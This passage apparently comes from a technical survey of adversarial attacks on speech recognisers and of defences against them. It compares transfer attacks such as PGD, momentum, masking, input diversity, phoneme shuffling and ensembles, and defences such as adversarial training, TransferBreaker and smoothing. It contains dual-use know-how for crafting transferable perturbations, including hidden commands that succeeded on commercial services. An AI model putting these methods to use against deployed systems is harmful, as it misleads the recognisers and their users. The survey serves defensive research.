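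The two tests set the step size differently, though. Dong and colleagues divided ε by the number of steps, so a run of any length could reach the limit. Chen, Zhao and colleagues fixed the step size at ε/5, so a run of two steps could reach only 40% of the limit. Some of the early rise therefore reflects a louder perturbation. The fixed step size can't directly explain the improvement after five steps, when samples can already reach the limit, although more of them may reach it later. On the two pairs the researchers examined most closely, transfer was best after 22 and 23 steps. Abdullah and colleagues' digit recogniser with MFCC features similarly showed no loss of transfer between 50 and 500 steps.

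If plain iteration does not overfit much on audio, momentum has less overfitting to reduce. That would explain, without relying on output length, why momentum improves transfer between recognisers less than between image classifiers. The argument is indirect, because Chen, Zhao and colleagues did not test momentum.

Audio attacks don't transfer freely even between models that output a single label. In the best case, an attack lowered the target model's accuracy by 58.6 points, but for many pairs the drop was below five. Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Perturbations made on a model called SincNet lowered the accuracy of another, GE2E, by 36.6 points, while those made on GE2E lowered SincNet's by only 4.3. Chen, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the target model's gradient. To a linear approximation, a perturbation capped at ε can raise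 the target model's loss by at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{target}}\|_1$, and that gradient is nearly four times as large for GE2E as for SincNet. The bound doesn't fully explain transfer, because the perturbation must also point in a direction that raises the target's loss. The model with by far the largest gradient, an older statistical design, lost less than five points to attacks made on most of the other models.

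The clearest evidence on variance tuning comes from sound classification. In *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain*, Tian, Long and colleagues (2025) attacked models that classify one-second clips of city noise. They used ε = 0.01, ten steps, and Wang and He's settings for variance tuning. Each attack combined two source models, one that takes the waveform and one that takes a mel spectrogram. It either weighted them equally or shifted weight at every step toward the model with less influence on the attack. The table gives average success on models other than the two sources.

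| Weights | Target models | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Five that take the waveform | 36.0% | 36.5% |
| Equal | Five that take a spectrogram | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Adaptive | Five that take the waveform | 36.5% | 39.8% |
| Adaptive | Five that take a spectrogram | 39.3% | 43.2% |

Variance tuning gained between half a point and four points on audio, compared with more than 25 on images. These audio models output one label, so long transcripts cannot explain the small gain. Using two source models at once is also an unlikely cause, because variance tuning still helped when Wang and He combined four image classifiers, raising success against an adversarially trained classifier from 39.4% to 67.6%. The neighbours' gradients seem to help less because of something about audio or audio networks. β may need a different value for sound, and neither audio study reports trying others.

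Every attack Tian and colleagues test uses momentum, so their results can't show how much momentum itself improves attacks on one-label audio classifiers. Running PGD and MI-FGSM on these classifiers with the same settings would be a simple way to measure this.

The paper did find that attacks with momentum transfer poorly between waveform and spectrogram models. MI-FGSM on the waveform model alone succeeded 96.0% of the time in the waveform domain and 19.0% in the spectrogram domain. On the spectrogram model alone, it succeeded 88.6% of the time in the spectrogram domain and 23.7% in the waveform domain. The paper calls these rates averages, but the matching figures for the combined attacks are identical to those for the two source models, so the high rates are probably white-box results. In-domain transfer is lower than these rates. Even so, a cross-domain success rate of 19 to 24% is poor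 for two networks that solve the same task and are both based on ResNet18.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) found an even sharper divide in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection*. They used iterative FGSM without momentum to attack detectors that label a recording as genuine or synthetic. Between detectors that used spectrograms and two kinds of cepstral coefficients, 96 to 100% of the attacks transferred, which left almost no room for momentum to improve transfer. None transferred from those detectors to one that used the raw waveform. Attacks made on the waveform detector transferred at a rate of 99% to spectrograms, but 39% and 64% to the two kinds of coefficients. All the feature-based detectors were ResNets and the waveform detector was not, so the two groups differed in architecture as well as input.

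Attacks also rarely transferred between waveform detectors of the same design trained on recordings of different lengths, succeeding at most 1% of the time. Abdullah and colleagues found that targeted attacks transferred between digit recognisers 99% of the time once the recognisers gave one label, so their result does not generalise well to other audio models.

Gao and colleagues tested only recognisers that take filterbank features, five in all, so their results don't cover transfer between filterbank and waveform models. Olivier and colleagues did transfer attacks from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which take waveforms, to Speech2Text, which takes filterbank features, but they used a much longer attack. No one has measured how much momentum would help a shorter attack transfer between a waveform model and Whisper, in either direction.

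## Changes to the attack that use properties of speech

Nothing in PGD or the momentum attacks depends on the input being speech. Researchers have tried to improve transfer by building in some knowledge of sound, often starting from a method that worked on images. Most of their changes fit into one version of the PGD step:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_S\Big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(M \odot \sum_j w_j \nabla_\delta L_j\big(T(x+\delta_k), y\big)\Big)\Big)$$

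M is a mask with a one for every sample that the attack may change and a zero for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies sample by sample. T is a random alteration of the recording, such as a short delay, which the attack redraws at every step. The index j runs over source models, each with its own loss $L_j$ and weight $w_j$. A loss can be computed from an internal layer instead of the transcript. With one source model and no mask or alteration, the attack is PGD. Each change should reduce overfitting to the quirks of a single source model, which momentum is also meant to reduce.

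### Leaving the silence alone

Speech-aware gradient optimisation (SAGO), which Gao and colleagues tested alongside momentum and variance tuning, is PGD with a mask. A voice activity detector marks where the speech is, and the mask sets the gradient to zero everywhere else. Because the sign of zero is zero, the updates don't change those samples. Gao and colleagues reason that recognisers may differ in how they respond to non-speech, so a perturbation confined to speech should transfer better between them.

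The mask is crude because the detector trims only the start and end of each recording, so the attack can still change the pauses between words.

SAGO can reach only some of the perturbations open to PGD, so it should not beat a well-optimised PGD on the source model, and it mostly doesn't. On other models it sometimes does far better. From Speech2Text-large to Whisper-tiny, on LibriSpeech at 30 dB, the WER was 36.05% with SAGO, 27.42% with MI-FGSM and 18.11% with PGD. From Whisper-tiny to Whisper-base, however, SAGO reached 48.14% and MI-FGSM 56.03%. Averaging the published 30 dB results over all target models other than the source shows a pattern:

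| Source models and speech | PGD | MI-FGSM | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech2Text, LibriSpeech | 23.3% | 27.8% | 40.7% |
| Speech2Text, LJ Speech | 22.0% | 25.4% | 27.8% |
| Whisper, LibriSpeech | 25.2% | 30.1% | 29.4% |
| Whisper, LJ Speech | 24.5% | 28.7% | 26.6% |

Across both perturbation limits, SAGO beat MI-FGSM in 41 of 48 results with a Speech2Text source model, but in only 10 of 32 with a Whisper source model.

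Gao and colleagues say the mask targets characteristics specific to speech, but that doesn't explain why it helps so much less on Whisper. Silence at the ends of the recordings may matter more. Log features are very sensitive to small changes in quiet passages, so PGD may raise Speech2Text's loss by making it transcribe words in the silence, where another recogniser detects nothing. Masking the ends would force the attack to disrupt the speech itself. If LibriSpeech clips have longer silent ends than LJ Speech clips, this would also explain the larger gain on LibriSpeech. The paper doesn't report how much the detector trimmed or how many errors were insertions, and either figure would help test this explanation. Louder perturbations can't explain the mask's benefit, because masking lowers the maximum total energy of a perturbation under the same cap.

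The mask and momentum change different parts of the loop, so an attack could use both. Gao and colleagues leave that combination to later work.

### Random changes to the recording

An adversarial image often stops working after a simple resize. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) therefore builds resizing into the attack. At each step, with probability one half, the attack enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 pixels, pads it with zeros to 330, and computes the gradient through both operations. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, which limits overfitting much as random crops do during training.

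With Inception v3 as the source model, input diversity raised iterative FGSM's success rate on Inception v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%, and MI-FGSM's from 36.6% to 63.9%. Success on the source model stayed at 99.9%. Momentum and input diversity gave similar gains on their own, and the gains largely added up when the two were combined.

For speech, Nafez and colleagues replaced resizing with mild changes to the sound. A step of the attack may randomly shift the recording in time, pad or crop it, change its volume, resample or stretch it slightly, shift its pitch, add faint noise, or filter some frequencies. The words stay the same, so the attack can keep using the same transcript. A time shift needs no adjustment with the CTC loss, because that loss sums over alignments, but an attack on one fixed alignment would also have to move its frame labels.

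Even a tiny shift should matter, because Whisper starts a new frame every 160 samples and a perturbation can depend on exactly where those frames begin. A delay of 80 samples moves every boundary to the middle of the old interval, so a perturbation that works both with and without the delay can't depend on the boundaries as closely. Another recogniser may divide the same recording differently.

Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026) altered speech more drastically in *Time Shuffle*. They cut each phoneme, or speech sound, into three pieces and shuffled the pieces within it. They report that people can no longer understand the result, yet the WER was only 20% for wav2vec 2.0 and 24% for a Conformer. They describe this as keeping 81% and 77% of normal performance, which is true of accuracy, but errors rose at least tenfold from 2% on clean speech. The WER of a third recogniser, CRDNN, rose from 2.9%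 to 47%.

From this they infer that recognisers rely mainly on patterns shorter than a phoneme, and that speech contains more of these patterns than any one model needs. An attack on the original recording may damage only the patterns that the source model happens to use. To reach more of them, they add gradients from three shuffled copies at every step:

$$g = \nabla_\delta L(x+\delta, y) + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3}\nabla_\delta L(\tau_m(x+\delta), y)$$

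where $\tau_m$ is a fresh shuffle. They compared this with other input changes on 300 LibriSpeech recordings, using wav2vec 2.0 as the source:

| Attack | wav2vec 2.0 (source) | Conformer | CRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Iterative FGSM | 143.8% | 12.4% | 15.8% |
| With gradients adjusted for shifts | 136.7% | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| With random masking of time intervals | 44.1% | 10.8% | 13.2% |
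| With injected noise | 35.7% | 16.9% | 19.3% |
| With input diversity | 55.2% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| With shuffled phonemes | 169.7% | 24.5% | 26.3% |

Input diversity and shuffling both helped considerably. Together they raised the WER to about 25% on the Conformer and 27% on CRDNN, though either change alone gave most of the benefit on the Conformer. Another method, which perturbs the recording's frequency representation, stopped working almost completely when combined with shuffling.

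These perturbations are loud. The limit was ε = 0.03, nearly nine times the larger limit in Gao and colleagues' tests. For speech with an RMS level of 0.1, the SNR could be as low as 10.5 dB, and the paper has no white-noise control to show how much damage noise of that strength does by itself. Shuffling computes four gradients per step, while iterative FGSM computes one. Iterative FGSM may not have converged, since 30 steps of ε/30 can bring a sample to the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction. This lack of convergence could explain why shuffling did more damage even on the source. Giving iterative FGSM 120 steps would make the comparison fairer. The paper doesn't compare shuffling with MI-FGSM, so it can't show whether shuffling beats momentum.

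### Disturbing internal layers

The cap on each sample limits how far the waveform can move, but an internal layer of the network has no such cap. Two perturbations of equal size can disturb that layer by very different amounts. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*, used this freedom to improve an existing adversarial image. Let F(x) be the output of a chosen layer and δ′ a perturbation that an ordinary attack has already found. Their refinement looks for a new perturbation δ, within the same limit, that maximises

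$$\big(F(x+\delta)-F(x)\big)\cdot\big(F(x+\delta')-F(x)\big)$$

The attack uses the old perturbation as a hint about the right direction. Suppose the old perturbation moves a layer's two values by (3, 1). Repeating that movement scores 10. A movement of (5, −1) scores 14, so the attack accepts a slightly different direction to get a larger disturbance. A movement of (0, 8) is the longest of the three but scores only 8.

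On CIFAR-10, ten steps of MI-FGSM followed by ten steps of this refinement lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy to 37.7%, compared with 45.1% for twenty steps of MI-FGSM. The refined attack was weaker on the source model, ResNet18, where it lowered accuracy to 11.3%, compared with 5.7% for MI-FGSM alone. The results depended on the choice of layer, and Huang and colleagues found the best one using only the source model. They measured how much the refinement disturbed each layer and chose the layer at the last peak.

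Nafez and colleagues adapted the method to speech with 25 steps for each stage. They applied it to the encoder output in Whisper and to the states just before the output layer in the CTC models. Those layers may be a poor choice, because Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* that lower layers of speech models gave better transfer. They attribute this to early layers encoding basic acoustic patterns that most recognisers need, while later layers depend more on how a particular network was trained.

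Their attack also chooses its direction differently. It starts from a targeted attack on DeepSpeech 2 and adds a term that pulls the perturbed recording's features towards those of a real recording $x_t$ of the target sentence:

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{attack}} + \beta\big(1 - \cos(E(x+\delta), E(x_t))\big)$$

E is a lower layer of a pretrained speech model, with WavLM working best of the three they tried, and cos measures how closely two sets of features point the same way. The attack lowers this loss instead of raising it. Jin and colleagues added the term to three existing attacks and tested the results on Whisper-large-v3:

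| Original attack | WER without the term | WER with it | SNR without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's | 51.4% | 77.1% | 8.8 → 8.8 dB |
| A version built for playback in a room | 59.7% | 78.0% | 7.6 → 8.1 dB |
| FAAG, a faster variant | 31.4% | 63.6% | 15.0 → 13.1 dB |

The term added a lot of errors. Extra loudness can't explain them in the first two rows, though it may explain some in the last row. All three attacks also did better with the term on two commercial services, from Alibaba and iFlytek.

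All of these perturbations are far louder than those in the 30 dB tests. At 8.8 dB, the perturbation has about 13% of the energy of the speech, some 130 times as much as at 30 dB. An automatic quality measure rated most of the recordings below 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. Noise alone still can't explain the errors, since white noise as strong as the speech gave Whisper's original large model a WER of only 32.6% in Olivier and Raj's tests. However, the added term pulls the audio towards another spoken sentence, and a second voice may confuse a recogniser more than noise does. The attacks are targeted on DeepSpeech 2, but on the other models Jin and colleagues count only errors against the original text, so they don't measure how often those models transcribed the chosen sentence.

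The results also qualify a claim by Xie and colleagues that their CTC-based attacks failed on Whisper because of its architecture. Attacks generated on DeepSpeech 2, which is also a CTC model, badly damaged Whisper's transcripts even without the added term. These attacks were stronger, which could explain the difference.

### Rebuilding the speech instead of adding noise

Liao and colleagues removed the limit on the waveform altogether. Their attack passes a recording through WavLM, changes the resulting features, and uses a vocoder, a network that generates sound from features, to make a new recording:

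$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = V(E(x)+\delta), \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|E(x)\|_2} \le 0.1$$

Here E is WavLM, V is the vocoder, and δ is a change to the features instead of to the samples. The attack runs for 50 steps to raise Whisper-small's loss on the correct transcript. A second term penalises abrupt changes in the features between frames and too much energy above 6,000 Hz in the sound.

Perturbed features may not correspond to any real sound. Generating the audio with a vocoder avoids this problem because the vocoder always produces a waveform, and the gradient passes through it. However, ε and SNR then no longer indicate how different the audio sounds. Flipping the sign of every sample leaves a waveform sounding the same, but the difference from the original has twice the amplitude of the speech, which gives an SNR of −6 dB. A vocoder can similarly change almost every sample without changing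 what people hear.

On Whisper-small, the attack was no stronger than the momentum methods. It produced a WER of 75.4%, compared with 61.1% for PGD, 77.7% for MI-FGSM and 78.8% for VMI-FGSM. Its advantage appeared on other models, with WERs of 53.0% on Whisper-large, 39.8% on a HuBERT recogniser and 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0. Across the transfer tests, its WER was on average 26.6 points higher than the strongest baseline's. Most of the waveform attacks hardly affected the two CTC models.

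MI-FGSM beat PGD on the source model, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found. Liao and colleagues' PGD run was short, so MI-FGSM may have made more progress simply because momentum keeps its steps more consistent.

The attacks have no common perturbation size, so Liao and colleagues tuned each one as they had tuned PGD, choosing the settings that did the most damage to the source model while keeping sound quality above a minimum. The attacks can still differ in sound quality above that minimum. This tuning may also put the waveform attacks at a disadvantage, because the setting that does the most damage to the source model is not necessarily the one that transfers best.

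Their evidence on audibility is better than most. Ten volunteers judged 86% of pairs of clean and altered clips indistinguishable, and people transcribed the altered speech with a WER of 5.5%. Whisper-small had a WER of 6.6% on speech rebuilt without the attack loss and 4.75% on the original recordings, so the vocoder causes few of its errors on the altered speech. They don't report the same control for the CTC models. In a small playback test with a loudspeaker and smartphones, the WER was 78.2% for altered speech and 7.5% for clean speech.

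### Several source models at once

A perturbation that works on several recognisers can't depend on the quirks of just one. The simplest method adds up their losses, but the model with the largest gradients can then dominate the sum. Suppose one model's gradients are typically ten times as large as those of the other two. If the three gradients at a sample are +5, −1 and −1, they add up to +3 and the attack increases the sample's value. Scaling each model's gradients to the same typical size gives +0.5, −1 and −1, which add up to −1.5, so the attack decreases the value.

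*Towards the transferable audio adversarial attack via ensemble methods* (2023) tried two remedies on DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo. One picks a random model at each step and uses only its gradient. The other combines all three but gives less weight to larger gradients. Both also set random parts of the input to zero, a form of dropout, and add noise to smooth the gradients. The targeted attacks hid five short commands in four-second music clips.

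On commercial services from Baidu, Alibaba and iFlytek, the random choice succeeded 69% of the time on average and the weighted combination 59%. The random choice's perturbations were louder, with an SNR of 13.3 dB against 17.7 dB, so its ten-point lead may not come from how it combines the models. Three earlier white-box attacks, each made on a single model, averaged 4 to 22%. Two attacks designed for commercial services, Occam and Disappeared Command, had higher reported rates than the random choice. Transfer also depended on dropout, peaking when the attack set half of the input to zero, so the comparison with older attacks can't show how much of the gain came from using three recognisers.

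*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that overfitting is a bigger problem in speech because recognisers differ more in architecture than image classifiers do. The attack optimises one perturbation on a varied set of convolutional and Transformer models in turn. Targeted attacks succeeded every time on 16 open-source recognisers, at an average SNR of 19.7 dB, and on four online services, at 21.9 dB. This is a large improvement on the zero transfers of 2020. But the perturbation started as a quiet synthetic recording of the command, so the audio already contained the command before any optimisation. The result is therefore partly about hiding a voice, and is weaker evidence that a recogniser can mistake faint noise for words.

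The common weakness attack (CWA) starts from a theory of what makes an ensemble useful. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, a study of image models, approximated each model's loss around the perturbation that would work best on it. If that best point is $p_i$ and the curvature there is $H_i$, an attack that ends up at x falls short of the best result on model i by about

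$$\tfrac12 (x-p_i)^\top H_i (x-p_i)$$

In one dimension, a distance of 0.1 and a curvature of 100 give a shortfall of 0.5. Reducing the curvature to 10 cuts the shortfall to 0.05, and halving the distance instead cuts it to 0.125. The attack therefore searches for a point close to every model's best point, where the loss is also flat.

For flatness, CWA first moves to a nearby point where the attack works less well and computes the gradient there. For closeness, it takes a small step on each model in turn and uses the total movement as its direction, which favours directions common to the models' gradients. Adding momentum gives MI-CWA. Against strongly defended image classifiers, MI-CWA beat momentum with averaged logits by 30%. This gain may not carry over to speech, where variance tuning, which also uses gradients from nearby points, added little.

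Nafez and colleagues ran MI-CWA on speech with six source models, which took about twelve times the computation of a single-model attack. On Polish speech, the WER of three defended recognisers was only about two points higher than under their single-model attack, for example 46.4% rather than 44.1% on Whisper-medium. But the six models were checkpoints from one training run and probably shared most of their quirks, so this result is weak evidence about how well an ensemble of different recognisers would work.

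### The attacks side by side

Most of the papers above use their own models, loudness limits and measures, so their results can't be ranked against each other. Nafez and colleagues came closest to a common test by running several attacks at the same 27 dB limit. They made each perturbation on a public model and tested it on a version fine-tuned with their defence, TransferBreaker. The attacks still differed in computation, because PGD took 1,000 steps and the others in the table took 50.

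| Attack | Whisper-medium, Polish | wav2vec 2.0, Polish | Whisper-medium, Portuguese | wav2vec 2.0, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.9% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 22.5% | 23.8% | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Momentum PGD with step halving | 24.2% | 24.8% | 21.7% | 32.7% |
| The same with input diversity | 26.0% | 26.3% | 24.9% | 34.3% |
| MI-FGSM with input diversity | 25.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 33.3% |
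| SAGO | 25.0% | 25.4% | 23.6% | 33.1% |
| Intermediate-layer attack | 23.6% | 24.1% | 22.1% | 31.2% |

No two attacks differ by more than 3.6 points on the same recogniser and language, and the results for MMS-1B are just as close. The fairest comparison is between momentum PGD with and without input diversity, because nothing else changes. Input diversity raised the WER in all six cases, by 1.4 to 3.2 points. PGD with 1,000 steps was not generally better than the other methods with 50.

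The differences are small largely because of the defence. Without it, the same momentum attack drove these fine-tuned models to WERs of 84 to 110%. Here the attacks add only about eight to ten points on average, which leaves little room for them to differ. The gap is larger as a share of the added errors. Averaged over all six cases, momentum PGD with input diversity added a third more errors than the intermediate-layer attack. The defence was also trained on perturbations from momentum PGD, which may put that attack at a disadvantage compared with the others.

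The target models are also derived directly from the source models and share many of their peculiarities, so an attack that overfits to its source loses less effectiveness on them than it would on an unrelated recogniser. SAGO's largest gains and the feature attack's clearest lead both came on models that shared no weights with the source, and this comparison includes no such model.

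## Training and filtering against these attacks

A developer can train a recogniser on perturbed speech, or clean up the audio before the recogniser receives it. Both approaches reduce the damage from PGD and related attacks, but the recogniser usually loses some accuracy on ordinary speech. How much they help depends heavily on whether the attacker accounts for the defence.

### Training on perturbed speech

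Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. For each batch of recordings, the program takes a few PGD steps against the current model, then updates the weights so that the model transcribes the perturbed recordings correctly. With θ for the weights, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximisation finds the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the model against it. According to *DARD* (2025), Goodfellow and colleagues first did this for images by averaging the losses on clean and FGSM images, and Mądry and colleagues then replaced FGSM with PGD.

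Adversarial training with PGD is slow because a ten-step attack adds ten backward passes before each update. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, noted that strong attacks take much longer to compute on speech than on images. The attempt at adversarial training for speech that they cited used single-step FGSM.

Nafez and colleagues argue that the task itself is also harder for recognisers. A classifier has to protect one decision per input, while Whisper makes a long series of them, each among more than 50,000 tokens. Their two CTC models allow a rough check, because they choose from far fewer symbols and don't feed their output back into the network. Before any defence, perturbations made on the public models added about 73 points of WER to the fine-tuned Whisper models and 80 to the CTC models. After standard adversarial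 training, they added 28 points to Whisper and only 17 to the CTC models. This fits the argument, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from vocabulary size and how much from the decoder building on its own mistakes.

In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues argued that adversarial training would not suit speech. It would lower accuracy on ordinary recordings, which customers would notice. It might also fail against signal-processing attacks, which make changes that feature extraction filters out. The altered and original recordings reach the network looking almost the same, so training on them could reduce accuracy without adding robustness. They also thought that white-box attacks posed little practical threat, because attackers rarely have a commercial system's weights and perturbations hardly ever transferred.

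Adversarial training does reduce accuracy, but by less than this suggests. The standard method raised the average clean WER of Nafez and colleagues' fine-tuned models from 16.4% to 20.3%, still below the 24.5% of the public models they started from. The argument about transfer fails for models fine-tuned from a public one. The point about signal-processing attacks remains open, since Nafez and colleagues did not test any.

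Das and Chau looked for a less demanding defence. They trained a recogniser's encoder to identify the speaker's accent (American or Indian) as well as to transcribe, hoping the extra task would force it to learn more robust features. After 2,000 steps of targeted PGD, they measured the WER of each model's output against the attacker's text. It was 67.0% for a model trained with CTC, a decoder and the accent task but decoding without CTC, and 49.8% for a model trained with the decoder alone, so the extra tasks made the attack harder. But the first model's WER had dropped from 100.7% after 500 steps and was still falling, so the extra tasks may mostly delay the attack.

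### TransferBreaker

Nafez and colleagues propose TransferBreaker, a defence for private models fine-tuned from a public one. The most likely attacker has only the public model, so TransferBreaker computes many of its training perturbations on a frozen copy of that model instead of the one being trained. It uses momentum PGD with only ten steps, and compensates for the short attack by making the perturbations louder than in the tests, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 22 dB instead of 27 dB.

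A linear approximation shows how this differs from standard adversarial training. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the model in training and $g_b$ that of the public model. With a cap of ε on each audio sample, the two methods try to reduce

$$\text{standard: } L_t + \varepsilon\|g_t\|_1 \qquad\qquad \text{public-model perturbations: } L_t + \varepsilon\, g_t^\top\mathrm{sign}(g_b)$$

Suppose $g_t$ is (2, −1, 1) and the signs of $g_b$ are (+, +, −). The second penalty is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the public model's perturbation does not raise the loss and there is nothing for training to correct. An attacker with the private model's gradient could still raise the loss by 4ε. Training on public-model perturbations is therefore easier, but it leaves the model vulnerable to anyone who can approximate its gradient.

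To cover some of that gap, half of the training perturbations come from a mixture of both models' gradients. At step j of ten, the attack adds this direction to its momentum sum:

$$(1-w_j)\frac{g_b}{\|g_b\|_1} + w_j\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_1}, \qquad w_j = 0.5\cdot\frac{j}{10}$$

The private model's share grows from 5% at the first step to 50% at the last. The perturbation starts out working on the public model and then adapts to the private one, which should favour weaknesses the two models have in common.

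The third part of the method penalises displacement inside the network. With h for the encoder's output and d for the number of values in it, the full training loss is

$$L(f_t(x), y) + 4\,L(f_t(x+\delta), y) + \frac{2.5}{d}\,\|h_t(x+\delta) - h_b(x)\|_2^2$$

The last term is a penalty that pulls the private model's representation of the perturbed recording towards the public model's representation of the clean one. Because the public model is frozen, the private model can't eliminate the penalty by giving every recording the same representation, as it could if it produced both representations. Dropping the penalty raised the WER under attack by 1.7 to 4.7 points across all nine cases tested.

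These are the averages over four recognisers and three languages, for perturbations made on the public models:

| Fine-tuning method | Clean WER | WER under attack | Added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% | 76.2 points |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% | 22.5 points |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% | 8.9 points |

TransferBreaker beats standard adversarial training in both columns. It also worked with only about two and a half hours of Finnish training speech, cutting Whisper-medium's attacked WER from 96.3% to 26.0% while raising its clean WER from 15.8% to 17.6%. On Polish speech compressed with a mobile phone codec, the defended models were more accurate than the undefended ones (15.6% WER against 17.8% for Whisper-medium), so the defense may not reduce accuracy on poor audio.

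Nafez and colleagues think that standard adversarial training does worse because it tries to protect against every possible perturbation and so constrains the model too much. Doubling its number of passes through the data lowered Whisper-medium's attacked WER on Polish only from 44.0% to 41.5%. Another, simpler reason is that TransferBreaker trains on perturbations from the same frozen model that supplies the test perturbations, which gives it an advantage in this test.

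### An attacker who knows the method

Nafez and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker who knows how TransferBreaker works but has neither the private model nor its training data. This attacker applies the method to the public model, using a different collection of speech, and computes perturbations on the resulting copy. Across six combinations of model and language, TransferBreaker's average WER was 15.8% on clean speech, 24.0% with perturbations from the public model, and 43.1% with perturbations from the copy. Knowing the method thus more than tripled the errors that the attack added.

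The results for Whisper-medium on Polish show what each part of the method contributes:

| Training | Clean | Attack from the public model | Attack from the attacker's defended copy | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 12.9% | 44.0% | – | 57.0% |
| Public-model perturbations only | 11.0% | 22.4% | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| The same, with the penalty | 10.8% | 19.5% | 56.6% | – |
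| Public-model and mixed perturbations | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.8% | – |
| All three parts (TransferBreaker) | 12.0% | 24.2% | 44.1% | 57.5% |

If attackers had only the public model, the third row, without mixed gradients, would be the best choice. Mixing gradients loses a few points against those attackers but gains about twelve against attackers who know the method.

Against better-informed attackers, TransferBreaker has little or no advantage over standard adversarial training. When the attacker used a defended copy, standard training had an average WER of 45.0% over the six combinations, less than two points worse than TransferBreaker. Nafez and colleagues give no error bars, so this difference may be chance. Under white-box attack, TransferBreaker's WER was between 54.5% and 61.0% in the four cases tested, always within 0.6 points of standard training. Both are much better than no defence,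 but their transcripts are still of little use because more than half the words are wrong.

Keeping the training data secret helps less than keeping the weights secret. Attacks on the same Whisper model reached 57.5% when the attacker used the private model itself, 48.6% with a copy trained on the private data, and 44.1% with a copy trained on other data.

Training Whisper-medium for one pass through 30 hours of Polish speech on a single consumer graphics card took 0.42 hours with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.91 hours with standard adversarial training and 5.20 hours with TransferBreaker. Much of TransferBreaker's extra time over standard adversarial training comes from its mixed perturbations, which need gradients from two models. Four passes with TransferBreaker took about 21 hours. At that rate, one pass through 1,000 hours of speech would take about a week. The finished recogniser runs as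 fast as an ordinary one.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing needs no retraining. It adds Gaussian noise to every recording before recognition to try to mask the finely tuned perturbation. For a classifier, the full method classifies many noisy copies of the input and outputs the most common label.

Whisper is a natural candidate because it copes well with random noise. Olivier and Raj tried smoothing on the multilingual Whisper-base, attacking it with PGD:

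| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean WER | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 90.3% | 80.4% |
| 0.02 | 9.6% | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| 0.03 | 18.9% | 37.6% | 27.8% |

The lower noise level removes most of the attack's damage but nearly triples the errors on clean speech. Raising the level to 0.03 makes every result worse, because the noise then causes more errors than it prevents.

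Voting could recover some accuracy, but Olivier and Raj found in their 2021 paper that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts. They therefore voted on each word, using an older tool called ROVER that aligns the transcripts and picks the most frequent word at each position. Suppose three noisy copies give "turn a light off", "burn the light off" and "turn the light of". A vote on whole sentences would tie, but ROVER would pick "turn the light off", which none of the copies produced.

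The defence used 16 copies of each recording and a DeepSpeech 2 model fine-tuned on noisy speech. With noise of 0.02, WER on 100 clean test recordings was 14%, compared with 8% for the undefended model, but WER under PGD at 35 dB fell from 63% to 34%. Without voting, WER was 19% on clean recordings and 35% under PGD. Voting therefore mostly reduces the errors caused by the defence's own noise, while the noise and fine-tuning provide the robustness. A targeted Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded, but it needed a perturbation loud enough for anyone to hear, at 8 dB instead of 27 dB.

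Smoothing is attractive partly because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Olivier and Raj adapted it to transcripts. If the noisy model stays within a chosen WER of some sentence with probability p, it will still do so more than half the time after any perturbation whose total size is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\big) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.02 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.026. But ten seconds of speech with an RMS level of 0.1 has a total size $\|x\|_2$ of 40, so the guarantee covers only perturbations quieter than about 64 dB. A perturbation at 35 dB has a size of 0.71, which is 28 times too large. The measured robustness at 35 dB therefore has no proof behind it. Computing p with useful confidence would also take tens of thousands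 of runs per sentence, which Olivier and Raj considered infeasible for a large recogniser.

### Cleaning the audio

Purification also adds noise to the recording, but then tries to remove it together with the perturbation. The purifier uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic data in many small steps. It adds only a little noise, so the network runs only the last few steps. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced AudioPure, which does this for audio classifiers, and reported that it outperformed adversarial training even against attacks designed to defeat it.

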